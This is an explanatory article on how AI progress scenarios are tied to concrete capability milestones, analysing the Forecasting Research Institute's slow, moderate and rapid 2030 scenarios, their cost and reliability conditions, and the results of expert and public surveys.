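# Mapping AI progress scenarios to concrete capability milestones

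## Progress scenarios, capability milestones and why they are joined

A progress scenario describes what AI systems will be able to do by a stated date if progress is slow, moderate or rapid. Economists, forecasters and government planners write such scenarios because nobody knows how capable AI will be in five or ten years, and many decisions about schools, labour markets and security must be made before then. Recent scenarios are often lists of tasks. For example, a list for 2030 might include finishing a software job that takes an experienced person five days, driving a taxi anywhere a human can, and washing the dishes as fast as a human does. Each item is a capability milestone, meaning a specified task that an AI system either can or cannot do to a stated standard.

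Adjectives such as "rapid" tell a reader very little about a progress scenario without a list of specific tasks. Two colleagues may both expect "rapid progress" by 2030, while one pictures an assistant that answers most of her email and the other pictures laboratories that run for months without a scientist in the building. They may not notice that they disagree until they are asked which tasks on a list an AI system will manage by the end of 2030. The list can also reveal agreement, since a self-described sceptic and an enthusiast may choose the same tasks.

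Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of work, has the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American think tank RAND Corporation, lists eight definitions in use and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to the differences between them. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and researchers directed and checked it. The report adds that people with similar training, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even under a shared definition. A task list can therefore clear up the confusion over definitions and make the remaining disagreement about what will happen easier to see.

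### From a vague claim to a milestone

Nobody could show that the claim "robots will soon help with the housework" is false, because a robot vacuum cleaner arguably helps already and "soon" sets no deadline. To be checkable, the claim needs a task, a date, a setting and a standard. For example, it could say that by the end of 2030 a robot will be able to empty a dishwasher in a kitchen where it has not worked before, within ten minutes, breaking no more crockery than a person would and costing no more per load than paying someone. Without the standard, a robot that took three hours and broke a plate every time would still, in a sense, have emptied the dishwasher.

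The standard, or threshold, is the level of cost, reliability, speed or difficulty at which a milestone counts as reached. It can distinguish two scenarios even when the task is almost the same. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists and others about three scenarios for 2030. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes in the slow-progress scenario, and do the dishes as quickly as people in the moderate one. Every capability on the list counted as achieved only if an AI system could do the task as inexpensively and reliably as humans do today. Without that condition, a single costly laboratory demonstration might be enough.

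A domain is a broad area of ability that includes many possible milestones. Karger and colleagues' scenarios cover the domains of research, problem-solving, creativity, agency (acting on someone's behalf, such as filling an online grocery cart) and robotics.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability, number or date attached, such as a 30 per cent chance that some robot meets the dishwasher standard by the end of 2030. Milestones and scenarios are not in themselves forecasts, because a person can write one without believing it will happen.

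### What scenarios are for

Scenario planning began as a way to make up for missing experience, not to predict the future. After the Second World War, American strategists had to plan for nuclear war between two armed powers, with no past example to learn from. Herman Kahn, a mathematician and physicist at RAND, wrote imagined futures as a substitute. Business planners later adopted the method and gave it more structure. In a common version, planners pick two large uncertainties, take the extremes of each, and work out the four worlds that result.

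The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) still takes this approach. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes five futures for policymakers, which GO-Science warns "are not predictions". GO-Science deliberately left out new government action and any largely benign future, so that every scenario would contain problems to solve. Omitting good outcomes would be a flaw in a forecast, but it makes sense for planning. A department can test a proposed policy against each future to see where it fails, which GO-Science calls stress-testing, or choose a future it wants and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, which is called backcasting.

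But scenarios without probabilities don't help a planner decide whether to put money into preparing for AI that disappoints everyone or AI that transforms the economy. Probability forecasts have nearly the opposite problem, since they are precise about small things. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic (2020) and his coauthor, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, called for reconciling the two approaches. They argued that scenarios often give too broad a picture of the future to be useful, and forecasts too narrow a one. They proposed attaching clusters of short-run questions to each scenario, so that the answers would show which future is getting closer.

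*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, has since turned a version of this into a procedure, as part of a joint project of RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team writes its scenarios in the usual way and breaks each one down into the forces that drive it, then into signals an observer could detect. The team turns the signals into forecasting questions and keeps those whose answers would be most informative. It revises the scenarios as the forecasts change.

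Milestone-based AI scenarios simplify this by including the signposts in the scenario itself. Joining the two gives the milestones a setting, so that readers can think about a whole world and how to live in it, and ties the scenario to things that somebody can check.

Adding milestones to a scenario makes it more vivid, but each one makes that exact scenario less probable. If a scenario has ten independent milestones, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Real milestones tend to be reached or missed together, so the true figure would be higher, but a long list will still rarely come true in full. Survey designers therefore ask which of several scenarios best matches the world overall, even if none fits exactly. This best-match question allows for an occasional wrong milestone, but it loses some precision about what the answer means.

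Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners agree in advance on which milestones should trigger a reassessment. For instance, anyone whose plan assumes slow progress would have to revisit it if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. But they warn against reacting to such milestones automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted tests that their designers expected to last for years, and none of these events alone changed policy dramatically.

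### Capability and adoption

Capability is what AI systems can do, and adoption is how much people and firms use them. If a driverless taxi can handle every road a human driver can, it has reached the capability milestone, even in a city that bans it. Karger and colleagues told their respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting new systems into existing work could delay adoption.

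Most scenario writers treat adoption separately from capability because people can hold independent beliefs about the two. Someone who expects little change in employment by 2035 may believe that AI will be weak, or that it will be strong but firms will be slow to reorganize around it. Both beliefs lead to the same jobs forecast, but a much better new model should weaken the first and hardly affect the second. Karger and colleagues make this point about the whole debate on AI and the economy, where a forecast of growth or employment is necessarily a joint forecast of capability and adoption.

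Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built the system; it is deployed in widely used products; and productivity, labour markets or security measurably change. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. The time between stages varies widely. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity, whereas ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory. Because these lags vary so much, an adoption forecast can't be made by adding a fixed number of years to a capability forecast. GO-Science treats capability and use as separate uncertainties. Two of its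 futures have the top score of 5 for capability, but one scores 2 for use and the other scores 5.

Capability and adoption are not completely separate. A cost condition brings in some economics, since a task does not count if an AI system can do it only at ten times a worker's wage. Sufficiently capable systems might also speed up their own deployment, as Sarma and colleagues note, which would tie adoption to capability more closely than in the past. Broad real-world abilities may also be hard to establish in a laboratory, so outsiders often learn what a system can do by watching people use it. If a robot could work in any home but nobody had put it into homes, it would be difficult to confirm that it had reached the milestone.

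### Resolution and conditional forecasts

A forecasting question resolves when someone settles its answer under rules fixed beforehand. The rules specify a date, a source of evidence and a way to treat awkward cases. Forecasters test whether a question is ready by considering whether a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will AI transform science by 2030?" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know what counts as transforming. The dishwasher question comes much closer to passing, though the clairvoyant might still ask how many kitchens the robot has to manage.

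Writing such rules is slow work, and even forecasting platforms with professional question writers still face disputes and annul questions. But clear rules let forecasters build a track record. Tetlock, in *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*, holds that clear forecasts can be measured for accuracy, and that these measurements will reveal what improves forecasting. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 per cent chance may have been sensible even if it does not happen, and only a long run of resolved questions can distinguish her from someone whose forecasts are slightly worse. A scenario made of many milestones helps somewhat, provided each milestone has its own question.

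A whole scenario is hard to resolve in this form because some parts will probably come true and others will not. Karger and colleagues instead asked respondents which scenario a panel of experts would judge to be the best overall match in 2030. A panel vote can resolve that question, but it measures the panel's opinion of the state of AI, which is close to the actual state of AI but not identical to it.

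Scenarios also allow conditional forecasts, which are forecasts made on the assumption that a given scenario has come about. "Economic growth will average 4 per cent if AI progress is rapid" is a conditional forecast. The same person's all-things-considered forecast mixes her expectations under every scenario, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is:

expected growth = Σ (probability of the scenario × expected growth in that scenario)

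A made-up example shows why it helps to separate the probability of a scenario from its effects. Ana gives rapid AI progress a 40 per cent chance and expects economic growth of 4 per cent if it happens and 2 per cent otherwise. Her overall forecast is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2, or 2.8 per cent. Ben gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance and expects growth of 10 per cent if it happens and 2 per cent otherwise. His overall forecast is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2, also 2.8 per cent. Their overall forecasts match even though they disagree about how likely rapid progress is and how much it would affect the economy. Karger and colleagues built their study around this separation. They asked each respondent for the probability of every scenario, and for forecasts both with and without assuming a particular scenario.

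The formula holds for averages, but Karger and colleagues asked for medians, the values that a respondent thinks the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Medians need not satisfy the formula, although a consistent respondent's overall median must still lie between her lowest and highest conditional medians. Most of the conditional forecasts can never be tested, because only one scenario can turn out to be the best match for 2030. Conditional forecasts also do not isolate the effects of AI. A world with rapid AI progress probably also has heavy investment and permissive regulation, and a respondent who imagines that world will include their effects in her forecast.

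### The kinds of evidence, and two recurring difficulties

Panel surveys ask the same group of people scenario questions repeatedly. The main one is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey round that fixed the scenario as rapid progress and asked when it would arrive. Superforecasters are people with a record of highly accurate forecasts in past tournaments.

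Other surveys cover a single domain, such as mathematics or robotics, in detail. Expert-rated scales grade AI systems by level. Governments have used this kind of expert judgement in their own scenarios, including four for 2030 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which appear in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Dated narratives, such as *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describe one future as a sequence of events.

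All of these rest on somebody's judgement about the future, whereas measured indices start from test results. One such index is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Another is the composite index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. The most direct evidence comes from comparing the milestones on a list with what existing AI systems can do, but it is available only for tasks that someone has tried to check.

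All of these methods face two difficulties. One is uneven progress, fast in some domains and slow in others. Sarma and colleagues expect that AI may stay "jagged" in this way, exceptional at some things and poor at others, and never develop general competence. Suppose that in 2030 AI systems can do a year's research in a week, but no robot can be trusted with a wine glass. It is unclear whether this would count as rapid or moderate progress. Karger and colleagues warned their respondents that progress might be uneven like this, but still asked them to choose one scenario "on balance", so each respondent had to decide how much weight to give research relative to household tasks.

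The other difficulty is that an overall label can hide experts' disagreements about separate domains. Two experts may both answer "moderate", one because she expects fast progress in research and hardly any in robotics, the other because he expects the opposite.

A scenario that combines fast research with fast robotics implies that the two will arrive together, so an expert who expects only one of them may reject the whole scenario. Rating each domain separately, to produce a capability profile, would avoid this problem. But five domains with three possible speeds each give 243 (3^5) profiles, which is too many to ask survey respondents to imagine. The scenario writer therefore has to pick a handful, and the choice depends on which domains she expects to move together, which experts disagree about.

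## The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, domain by domain

The Forecasting Research Institute's three scenarios each describe, in roughly 300 words, what AI can do at the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and an effective collaborator in the moderate one. In the rapid scenario, it competes with the best human minds and can surpass them. Murphy and colleagues first presented the scenarios to the LEAP panel in June 2025, and Karger and colleagues reused them in their economics survey between October 2025 and February 2026.

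| Domain | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and helps to clean and analyse data, but rarely finds a new, workable solution to a hard problem | Runs laboratories with human assistants and makes rapid but incremental advances, for example in solar cells or fusion components | Does years of research in days, weeks or months, and creates technologies such as new energy-storage materials or personalized cancer cures |
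| Problem-solving | Handles about half of freelance software jobs that take a person about 8 hours; resolves most customer complaints | Handles almost all freelance software jobs of up to 5 days; could replace nearly all of a customer service team | Does at least as well as any human freelance programmer, customer service agent, paralegal or administrator |
| Creativity | Writes respectable short stories, but its novels need heavy rewriting; makes a 3-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major-label release | Drafts a novel that a mainstream publisher could release after normal editing; makes a 5-minute song as good as the best label releases | Writes a novel of Pulitzer or Booker standard and turns it into a film; makes an album of Grammy Album of the Year standard |
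| Agency | Matches a competent assistant on well-defined household errands of up to an hour; plans and books a week's family holiday | Rearranges the holiday when weather or delays disrupt it; manages business projects that last several days | Negotiates the book and film contracts, markets both works, and runs the publisher and the studio as well as highly competent chief executives |
| Robotics | Robots do simple kitchen chores in some homes and repetitive precision work in factories; no car can drive everywhere a human can | Robots do the same chores in any American home and switch between factory tasks; taxis drive anywhere a human can | Robots do chores and repairs in any home in the world and the most dexterous factory work; taxis are 99.9 per cent safer than human drivers and can go off-road |

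The original text has no domain headings. Karger and colleagues named the five domains in a follow-up question, and some milestones could fit more than one. In the rapid scenario, for instance, a single AI agent writes a novel, adapts it, negotiates the contracts and launches the marketing, which combines creativity with agency.

### The question and the two conditions

The two surveys use the same sketches, but their questions differ. Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Karger and colleagues asked how likely each scenario was to be an expert panel's most common choice. A respondent certain that 60 per cent of the panel would choose moderate and 40 per cent slow should answer 60 and 40 to the first question, but 100 and 0 to the second.

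The LEAP question is about which scenario best matches "the general level of AI progress", while the economics survey is about which best matches "the world as it is then". Respondents thinking about the world might give some weight to how many firms use AI, even though both surveys told them to consider only capability. The economics survey also reminded respondents that they might be unsure both about AI and about how experts would judge it. It then showed them the average answers from an early LEAP sample, which may have encouraged some to stay close to those numbers.

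In both surveys, a capability counts as achieved only if it meets a cost condition and a reliability condition. The computing must cost no more than the salary of a suitable 2025 professional "using the same amount of time to attempt the task", which can be read in two ways. Suppose a programmer earns $60 an hour and needs eight hours for a job that an AI system finishes in half an hour. The system may use $480 of computing if "the same amount of time" means the programmer's eight hours, but only $30 if it means the system's half hour. On the stricter reading, a system that did three years of research in three days could spend only three days' pay on computing. Karger and colleagues explain the condition as requiring AI to do the task as inexpensively as humans do today, which fits the looser, eight-hour reading better.

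The condition covers only the cost of computing. That makes sense for software, where computing is most of the cost, but much less for robots. A household robot that cost half a million dollars to build could meet the condition if its processors were cheap to run, even though the robot itself would be expensive.

To meet the reliability condition, an AI system must usually be at least as reliable as professionals who do the task. Murphy and colleagues specified professionals "in 2025", but the economics survey omitted the year. The year could matter because many professionals will probably use AI to check their work by 2030. An AI system might match a bookkeeper working without AI in 2025 and still make more mistakes than a bookkeeper using AI in 2030. Karger and colleagues probably meant the 2025 standard too, since their summary compares AI with humans "today".

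Neither survey sets a success rate, and both allow the meaning of "reliably" to vary with context. Some milestones also relax the condition. For example, the slow scenario's kitchen robots need occasional human guidance, which a professional housekeeper would not need, so respondents have to assume that the specific description overrides the general rule.

### The software ladder

The software milestones come closest to a numerical scale. In the slow scenario, AI succeeds at about half of jobs lasting about eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it succeeds at almost all jobs lasting five days. The rapid scenario has no job length or success rate, only the condition that no human freelancer can outperform AI.

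Five working days is 40 hours, so the step from slow to moderate may look like a fivefold increase. But the success share also rises, and that makes the step much larger. Suppose, as a simplification, that an AI system's chance of failing is the same in every hour of work. The share of jobs it completes then falls by half each time the job gets longer by a fixed amount:

share completed = 0.5^(t / h)

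Here t is the length of the job, and h is the length at which the system completes half of the jobs. In the slow scenario, h is eight hours. If "almost all" means 95 per cent, a system that completes almost all 40-hour jobs needs an h of about 540 hours, which is more than three months of full-time work and nearly 70 times the h in the slow scenario.

The moderate milestone is somewhat easier than this because it covers all jobs of up to five days, and many of those are short. If job lengths were spread evenly between zero and 40 hours, an h of about 270 hours would be enough, which is still more than 30 times the slow figure. These numbers are only illustrations, since real systems may not fail at a constant rate, but they show that comparing the ladder's milestones by job length alone would be misleading.

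"Half of all jobs" is ambiguous too. One system might complete the same half of the jobs every time, such as all the website repairs and none of the database work. Another might have an even chance of completing each job. A client could safely give the website repairs to the first system but would have to check everything the second one did. The reliability condition suggests the scenario describes the first kind of system, since a freelancer who failed at random half the time would not keep many clients.

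The slow and moderate scenarios use an experienced human only to measure how long a job is, and the AI system has to finish it to an acceptable standard. In the rapid scenario, the system has to do at least as well as every human freelancer. The sketch does not specify whether this refers to quality, speed or price, which matters because a mediocre program could beat everyone on price. It is also unclear whether the human freelancers of 2030 may use AI. If they may, the strongest competitor would be a person working with the same AI system, and it could be hard to show that the system alone was at least as good.

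The word "freelance" also matters, because freelance jobs tend to come with a written brief, a limited scope and a client who accepts or rejects the result, while many salaried engineers spend years learning one company's code and deciding what to build next. The online summary by Karger and colleagues omits the word and describes AI "outperforming all software engineers", which is a much stronger claim.

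### The household robot ladder

The household robot milestones change in more ways than the software ones, and most of the changes have no numbers attached.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Make coffee; load and unload a dishwasher | The same | Make the most popular local hot drink; wash and put away dishes by local custom; fix plumbing faults that come up |
| Homes | Some modern homes with a consistent layout | Any home in the United States | Any home in the world |
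| Speed | Slower than most people | As fast as most people | Faster than most people |
| Human guidance | Occasional | None | None |

The tasks are the same in the slow and moderate scenarios, but in the moderate one the robot does them faster, in more varied homes and without help. This is good design because a tester could run the same chores in 2028 and 2030 and see what had improved. In the rapid scenario the tasks change too, so a robot that could make tea and wash up perfectly in every country but could not stop a leak would fall between moderate and rapid.

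The robotics scenarios all compare robots with "most humans" rather than the best ones. In the rapid scenario, a robot has to beat a typical person at doing the dishes, whereas an AI programmer has to match or beat every freelancer. Most people cannot fix a broken pipe, so being faster than most of them is easy, but the general reliability condition would require the robot to be as dependable as a professional plumber.

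"Any home" is also hard to test literally. If a robot succeeded in all of 100 randomly chosen American homes, testers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it would fail in fewer than about 3 per cent of homes. The country has well over 100 million homes, so the robot could still fail in millions of them. In practice, a panel would presumably accept a robot that worked almost everywhere.

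The economics survey had a separate robot question that avoids several of these problems. Respondents gave the probability that the median member of an expert panel will agree that a household robot meeting set criteria exists at the end of 2030. The robot must be on sale, and a single robot must do at least four of five chores as well as the median human: filling and emptying the dishwasher, doing the laundry from hamper to wardrobe, unloading groceries, cooking basic meals and vacuuming. It must succeed in more than 99 per cent of attempts. These criteria exclude laboratory prototypes and collections of single-purpose machines. However, defining this one milestone took about 100 words, and a panel still has to decide whether it has been met.

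### Which milestones can be tested

Testers could start checking some of the milestones now. For the software milestone in the slow scenario, they could collect a few hundred finished freelance jobs that took experienced programmers about eight hours each, give the same briefs to an AI system, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing who did the work. The song milestones already specify blind judging, so testers would only have to decide which record label releases to use and whether the AI system gets one attempt or may submit the best of a thousand.

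The most exact definition in the text is for self-driving cars. Level 5, the highest level on a standard engineering scale, means that a car can drive on any road in its region of the world in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably handle. This excludes white-out snowstorms and flooded roads. A company could run driverless taxis in every American city and still not reach Level 5 if its cars had to stop in rain that human drivers can handle. Transport would then look very different from today's, but progress on driving would still match the slow scenario.

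The rapid scenario's driving milestone is exact but would be hard to measure. A taxi that is 99.9 per cent safer than human drivers has a thousandth of their crash rate. If human drivers had one serious crash per million miles, the taxis could have only one per billion, and testers would need several billion miles of driving to estimate the rate.

Other milestones depend on taste or expert judgement. Reasonable editors will disagree about which short stories are "respectable", and listeners about which songs have "exceptional emotional depth". The moderate scenario's novel is easier to judge, because a tester could send manuscripts to mainstream publishers and see whether they would release them after normal editing. Research milestones may also take years to judge, because it often becomes clear only after manufacturers have tried to use a new battery material whether it is an improvement,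 as in the moderate scenario, or "game-changing", as in the rapid one.

Some sentences in the scenarios describe limits on AI. In the slow scenario, AI systems rarely solve hard problems in new ways, their novels still need heavy rewriting, and no car has reached Level 5. These limits help separate the scenarios, since otherwise a rapid-progress world would also satisfy every part of the slow one. But a respondent can't treat the slow scenario as a minimum, because it also requires that AI not go much further.

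A few sentences make the scenarios easier to picture but describe adoption rather than capability, although the text is supposed to exclude adoption. In the slow scenario writers get a small productivity boost, and in the moderate one people still run the boardrooms. Companies might keep human directors for legal reasons long after AI could do their work, so a human boardroom in 2030 would be little evidence of what AI systems can do.

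### How differently people read the same sketch

Even readers who know the field well disagree about how much AI can do in the slow scenario. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) called it "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the Institute, replied that most of the scenario's capabilities seemed close to what AI systems could already do in 2025. Connacher Murphy, the LEAP paper's lead author, added that some people thought the whole scenario had already come true.

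Much of this disagreement is about how well AI has to do each task. Bouchard took the slow scenario to mean that AI could largely automate the work of software engineers, novelists and personal assistants. Tereick took it to mean that AI could do some of their tasks without replacing them. The sketch supports Tereick on novelists, because people still have to heavily rewrite AI's novels. It is less clear on assistants, because AI matches a competent one on any well-defined household errand of up to an hour, and such errands make up much of an assistant's day.

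Readers may also differ on whether the tasks are a complete list. Bouchard suspected that some people imagine an AI system that can do only the tasks in the text, while others take them as examples of thousands more. A robot that can load a dishwasher in any home can probably also clear a table, but it may not be able to fold a fitted sheet. Karger and colleagues treat the tasks as examples in their online summary. They describe rapid-progress robots as able to do "nearly all in-home and industrial tasks" faster than humans, although the household chores in the full text are hot drinks, dishes and plumbing. An economist who followed the summary would probably forecast greater effects on employment than one who considered only the listed chores.

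### Steps of unequal size

The text doesn't define a step in one domain as equal to a step in another, and songs, software and dishes have no common unit. The agency milestones start with errands of up to an hour, move to projects of several days, and end with an AI system running a film studio. The holiday-planning milestone changes much less. The slow-progress system books the trip, and the moderate one also changes the bookings when a flight is late. A system that could book the trip would probably not need a great advance to change the bookings too.

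A single milestone can also cover a wide range. In the rapid scenario, researchers reduce years of work to "days, weeks, or months". Finishing a three-year project in three months is a twelvefold speed-up, while finishing it in three days is about a 365-fold speed-up. Both count as rapid progress, but they would probably have very different effects on the economy.

One way to compare steps is by when each milestone is expected to arrive. Bouchard did this for the slow scenario's kitchen robots and argued that they were too ambitious for a minimum scenario. Forecasters on Metaculus expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032. In the discussion of titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, she also cited Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas, who expected general-purpose humanoid robots for household chores to take about another decade.

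These forecasts are weaker evidence than they first appear. The slow scenario's robot works slowly, in some homes, with occasional help. It is neither reliable nor general, so it could easily arrive several years before the robots in the other forecasts. Those robots are more like the moderate scenario's, and the forecasts suggest that even an optimist about AI might not expect the moderate robot milestone by 2030. Someone could therefore expect moderate progress in software and slow progress in robotics without being unusually pessimistic about robots.

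### What the text leaves out

No scenario describes a world where progress stops. One commenter on Bouchard's post suggested that the slow scenario should be one where AI capabilities do not improve significantly after 2025, though people may use AI more. Bouchard wanted a similar lower scenario, partly because she worried that the existing options would push answers upwards. At the upper end, no scenario goes beyond an AI system that outperforms the best people in a wide range of jobs.

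The best-match rule assigns outcomes more extreme than the three scenarios to the nearest one. The panel should choose slow if AI stagnated and rapid if AI went far beyond the best humans. Murphy defended the rule and said the question was never meant to capture the extremes. He would not use it to inform his own views on them.

The rule works for deciding which scenario came closest, but it makes conditional forecasts ambiguous. An economist predicting growth under rapid progress could consider only the world the scenario describes, or every world closer to rapid than to moderate, including some where AI advances much further. Her forecast would probably be higher in the second case, and the survey's instructions do not specify which interpretation to use.

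The sketches also contain no milestones for teaching, diagnosing patients, breaking into computer networks or persuading people. They don't mention AI systems that design better AI systems, although this could affect how quickly all the other milestones arrive. Most of these omissions do little harm in a general question about progress, but they would matter more in a study of danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* draws on a later LEAP wave that covered catastrophes, financial losses from cybercrime and other harms, and many of that wave's questions came with specific progress scenarios. If a scenario contains no milestone for hacking, respondents have to guess how well the AI system can hack before they can forecast losses from cybercrime.

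### Brevity and completeness

These gaps have obvious fixes, but each would make the survey longer. titotal pointed out that the LEAP question already ran to three and a half pages and had no reminder at the end of what respondents were being asked. Respondents would spend most of their effort absorbing and comparing the sketches. Murphy described a trade-off between parsimony and completeness. His team tested a version with a section on current capabilities, which might have reduced the disagreement about how far the slow scenario was from 2025. But he noted that longer surveys also produce worse answers, because respondents get tired and take less care.

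An extra scenario creates much more work for respondents when they also have to make conditional forecasts. The economics survey covered about a dozen outcomes, such as growth and unemployment, for both 2030 and 2050. One more scenario would have added two forecasts per outcome, or about 24, to a survey that took eight hours on average. Sketching all 243 capability profiles at 300 words each would take more than 70,000 words.

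But respondents could rate each domain separately without new sketches, because the existing milestones describe three levels for each domain. The number of combinations becomes unmanageable only if respondents also have to predict growth or employment for each combination.

As a simpler way to learn about uneven progress, Karger and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100 points among the five domains according to which would have the largest economic impact if it alone advanced. Someone who gives 60 points to robotics probably thinks that fast research would do little for the economy while robots remain clumsy. The answers can't replace separate forecasts for each combination, because they don't include growth rates or cover the effect of two domains advancing together.

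The Institute also responds by asking different kinds of questions. Murphy described LEAP as a portfolio of questions, of which the three-scenario question is the most focused on brevity. Others cover single outcomes, such as scores on a mathematics test or the share of taxi trips in driverless cars. These are much easier to settle, but each covers only a small part of what AI can do.

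## What panels answered when asked to choose among three scenarios

LEAP panellists first answered the three-scenario question in the summer of 2025. The average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario at the end of 2030 and 28 per cent to choose slow, leaving about 49 per cent for moderate. In the economics survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14.0 per cent, moderate 47.4 per cent and slow 38.6 per cent.

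LEAP panellists predicted how a vote would split among the three scenarios, while the economists gave the probability that each scenario would win that vote. The economists seem to expect slower progress, but the two sets of answers aren't directly comparable.

The groups also had different members. LEAP's first waves included 68 economists who specialize in AI, most of them professors, and 76 people from industry, about a quarter of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has computer scientists, policy researchers, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. An average for such a group leaves out much of the variation in their forecasts. Across all their early questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

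### The economics survey

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3 per cent) completed the survey. After removing people who did not meet their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 from policy organizations. They combined the last two groups as "AI experts". Superforecasters responded at a much higher rate, with 38 of the 54 invited completing the survey. 401 members of the public also completed it.

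| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6 (17–60) | 47.4 (32–65) | 14.0 (7–20) |
| AI experts | 38.1 (17–60) | 45.9 (30–60) | 16.1 (5–20) |
| Superforecasters | 45.0 (30–66) | 42.4 (30–55) | 12.6 (5–15) |
| General public | 40.8 (20–60) | 41.0 (30–55) | 18.1 (5–25) |

*Average probability in per cent, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.*

Every group considered rapid progress the least likely scenario. Superforecasters were the only group that gave the slow scenario a higher average probability than the other two. But the groups' averages for the slow scenario differ by at most 7 percentage points, while the middle half of AI experts' estimates for it ranged from about 17 to 60 per cent. Whether someone works on AI is therefore a very poor guide to which scenario they expect.

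Karger and colleagues emphasize that the average economist gave a 61.4 per cent probability to moderate or rapid progress, and conclude that most respondents expect significant advances by 2030. That is a fair summary, but it groups the moderate scenario with the rapid one. It would be equally accurate to group moderate with slow and report that economists see an 86 per cent chance that AI will fall short of the rapid scenario.

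The low response rate calls for caution because people who spend eight hours on a survey about AI are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignored the invitation. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than the invited group as a whole. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups to correct for experience and location, which changed the results little, but they could not correct for interest in AI. The survey also provides little evidence about the views of the most famous economists, because the final sample includes only two of the Nobel laureates and other well-known figures the researchers invited.

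### The LEAP panel's second answer

The LEAP panel answered an abridged version of the economics survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026, which made a closer comparison possible. Karger and colleagues report the medians for both samples.

| Group | Economics survey: slow / moderate / rapid | LEAP, February 2026: slow / moderate / rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40 / 50 / 10 | 25 / 50 / 20 |
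| AI experts | 30 / 50 / 15 | 20 / 55 / 23 |
| Computer scientists | not surveyed | 25 / 51 / 15 |
| All experts | 30 / 50 / 10 | 24 / 50 / 20 |
| Superforecasters | 41 / 46 / 10 | 26 / 54 / 15 |
| General public | 30 / 45 / 19 | 28 / 49 / 20 |

*Median probability in per cent. The three medians need not add up to 100, because the middle answer for each scenario can come from a different person.*

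The LEAP experts were twice as confident in rapid progress as the experts in the economics survey. The mix of professions explains some of this, since economists made up 57 per cent of the experts in the economics survey and only 23 per cent in LEAP. But the same gap appears among economists alone. LEAP's economists all study AI, while most of those in the economics survey study growth and technology in general. People who expect a technology to matter may be more likely to specialise in it.

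The superforecasters' median for the slow scenario also differed, at 41 per cent in the economics survey and 26 per cent in LEAP. Specialization can't explain this gap, because neither group consists of AI specialists. Karger and colleagues suggest that timing may have played a part, since many people answered the economics survey months before the LEAP wave began. If so, superforecasters changed their views considerably over one winter, while the public's views hardly changed.

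The answers were also much closer together in LEAP. A quarter of the experts in the economics survey gave the slow scenario at least 60 per cent, while three-quarters of those in LEAP gave it less than about 31 per cent. This may be because LEAP panellists had seen these scenarios before in a question about vote shares, and some may have answered as if they were being asked about vote shares again. Someone sure that AI will progress slowly would give the slow scenario a probability of nearly 100 per cent, but might still expect a quarter of the panel to vote for another scenario.

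It is harder to tell whether the LEAP experts had changed their minds since the first wave. Their average answers in 2025 were 23 per cent for rapid and 28 per cent for slow, and their median answers in February 2026 were 20 and 24 per cent. The later figures may be lower only because they are medians, which can easily differ from averages by a few points. In the economics survey, for example, the economists' average for rapid was 14 per cent and their median was 10 per cent.

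A question that the Forecasting Research Institute repeated in spring 2026 provides better evidence of change. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which compares technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. However, these forecasts are about impact by 2040, not capability in 2030.

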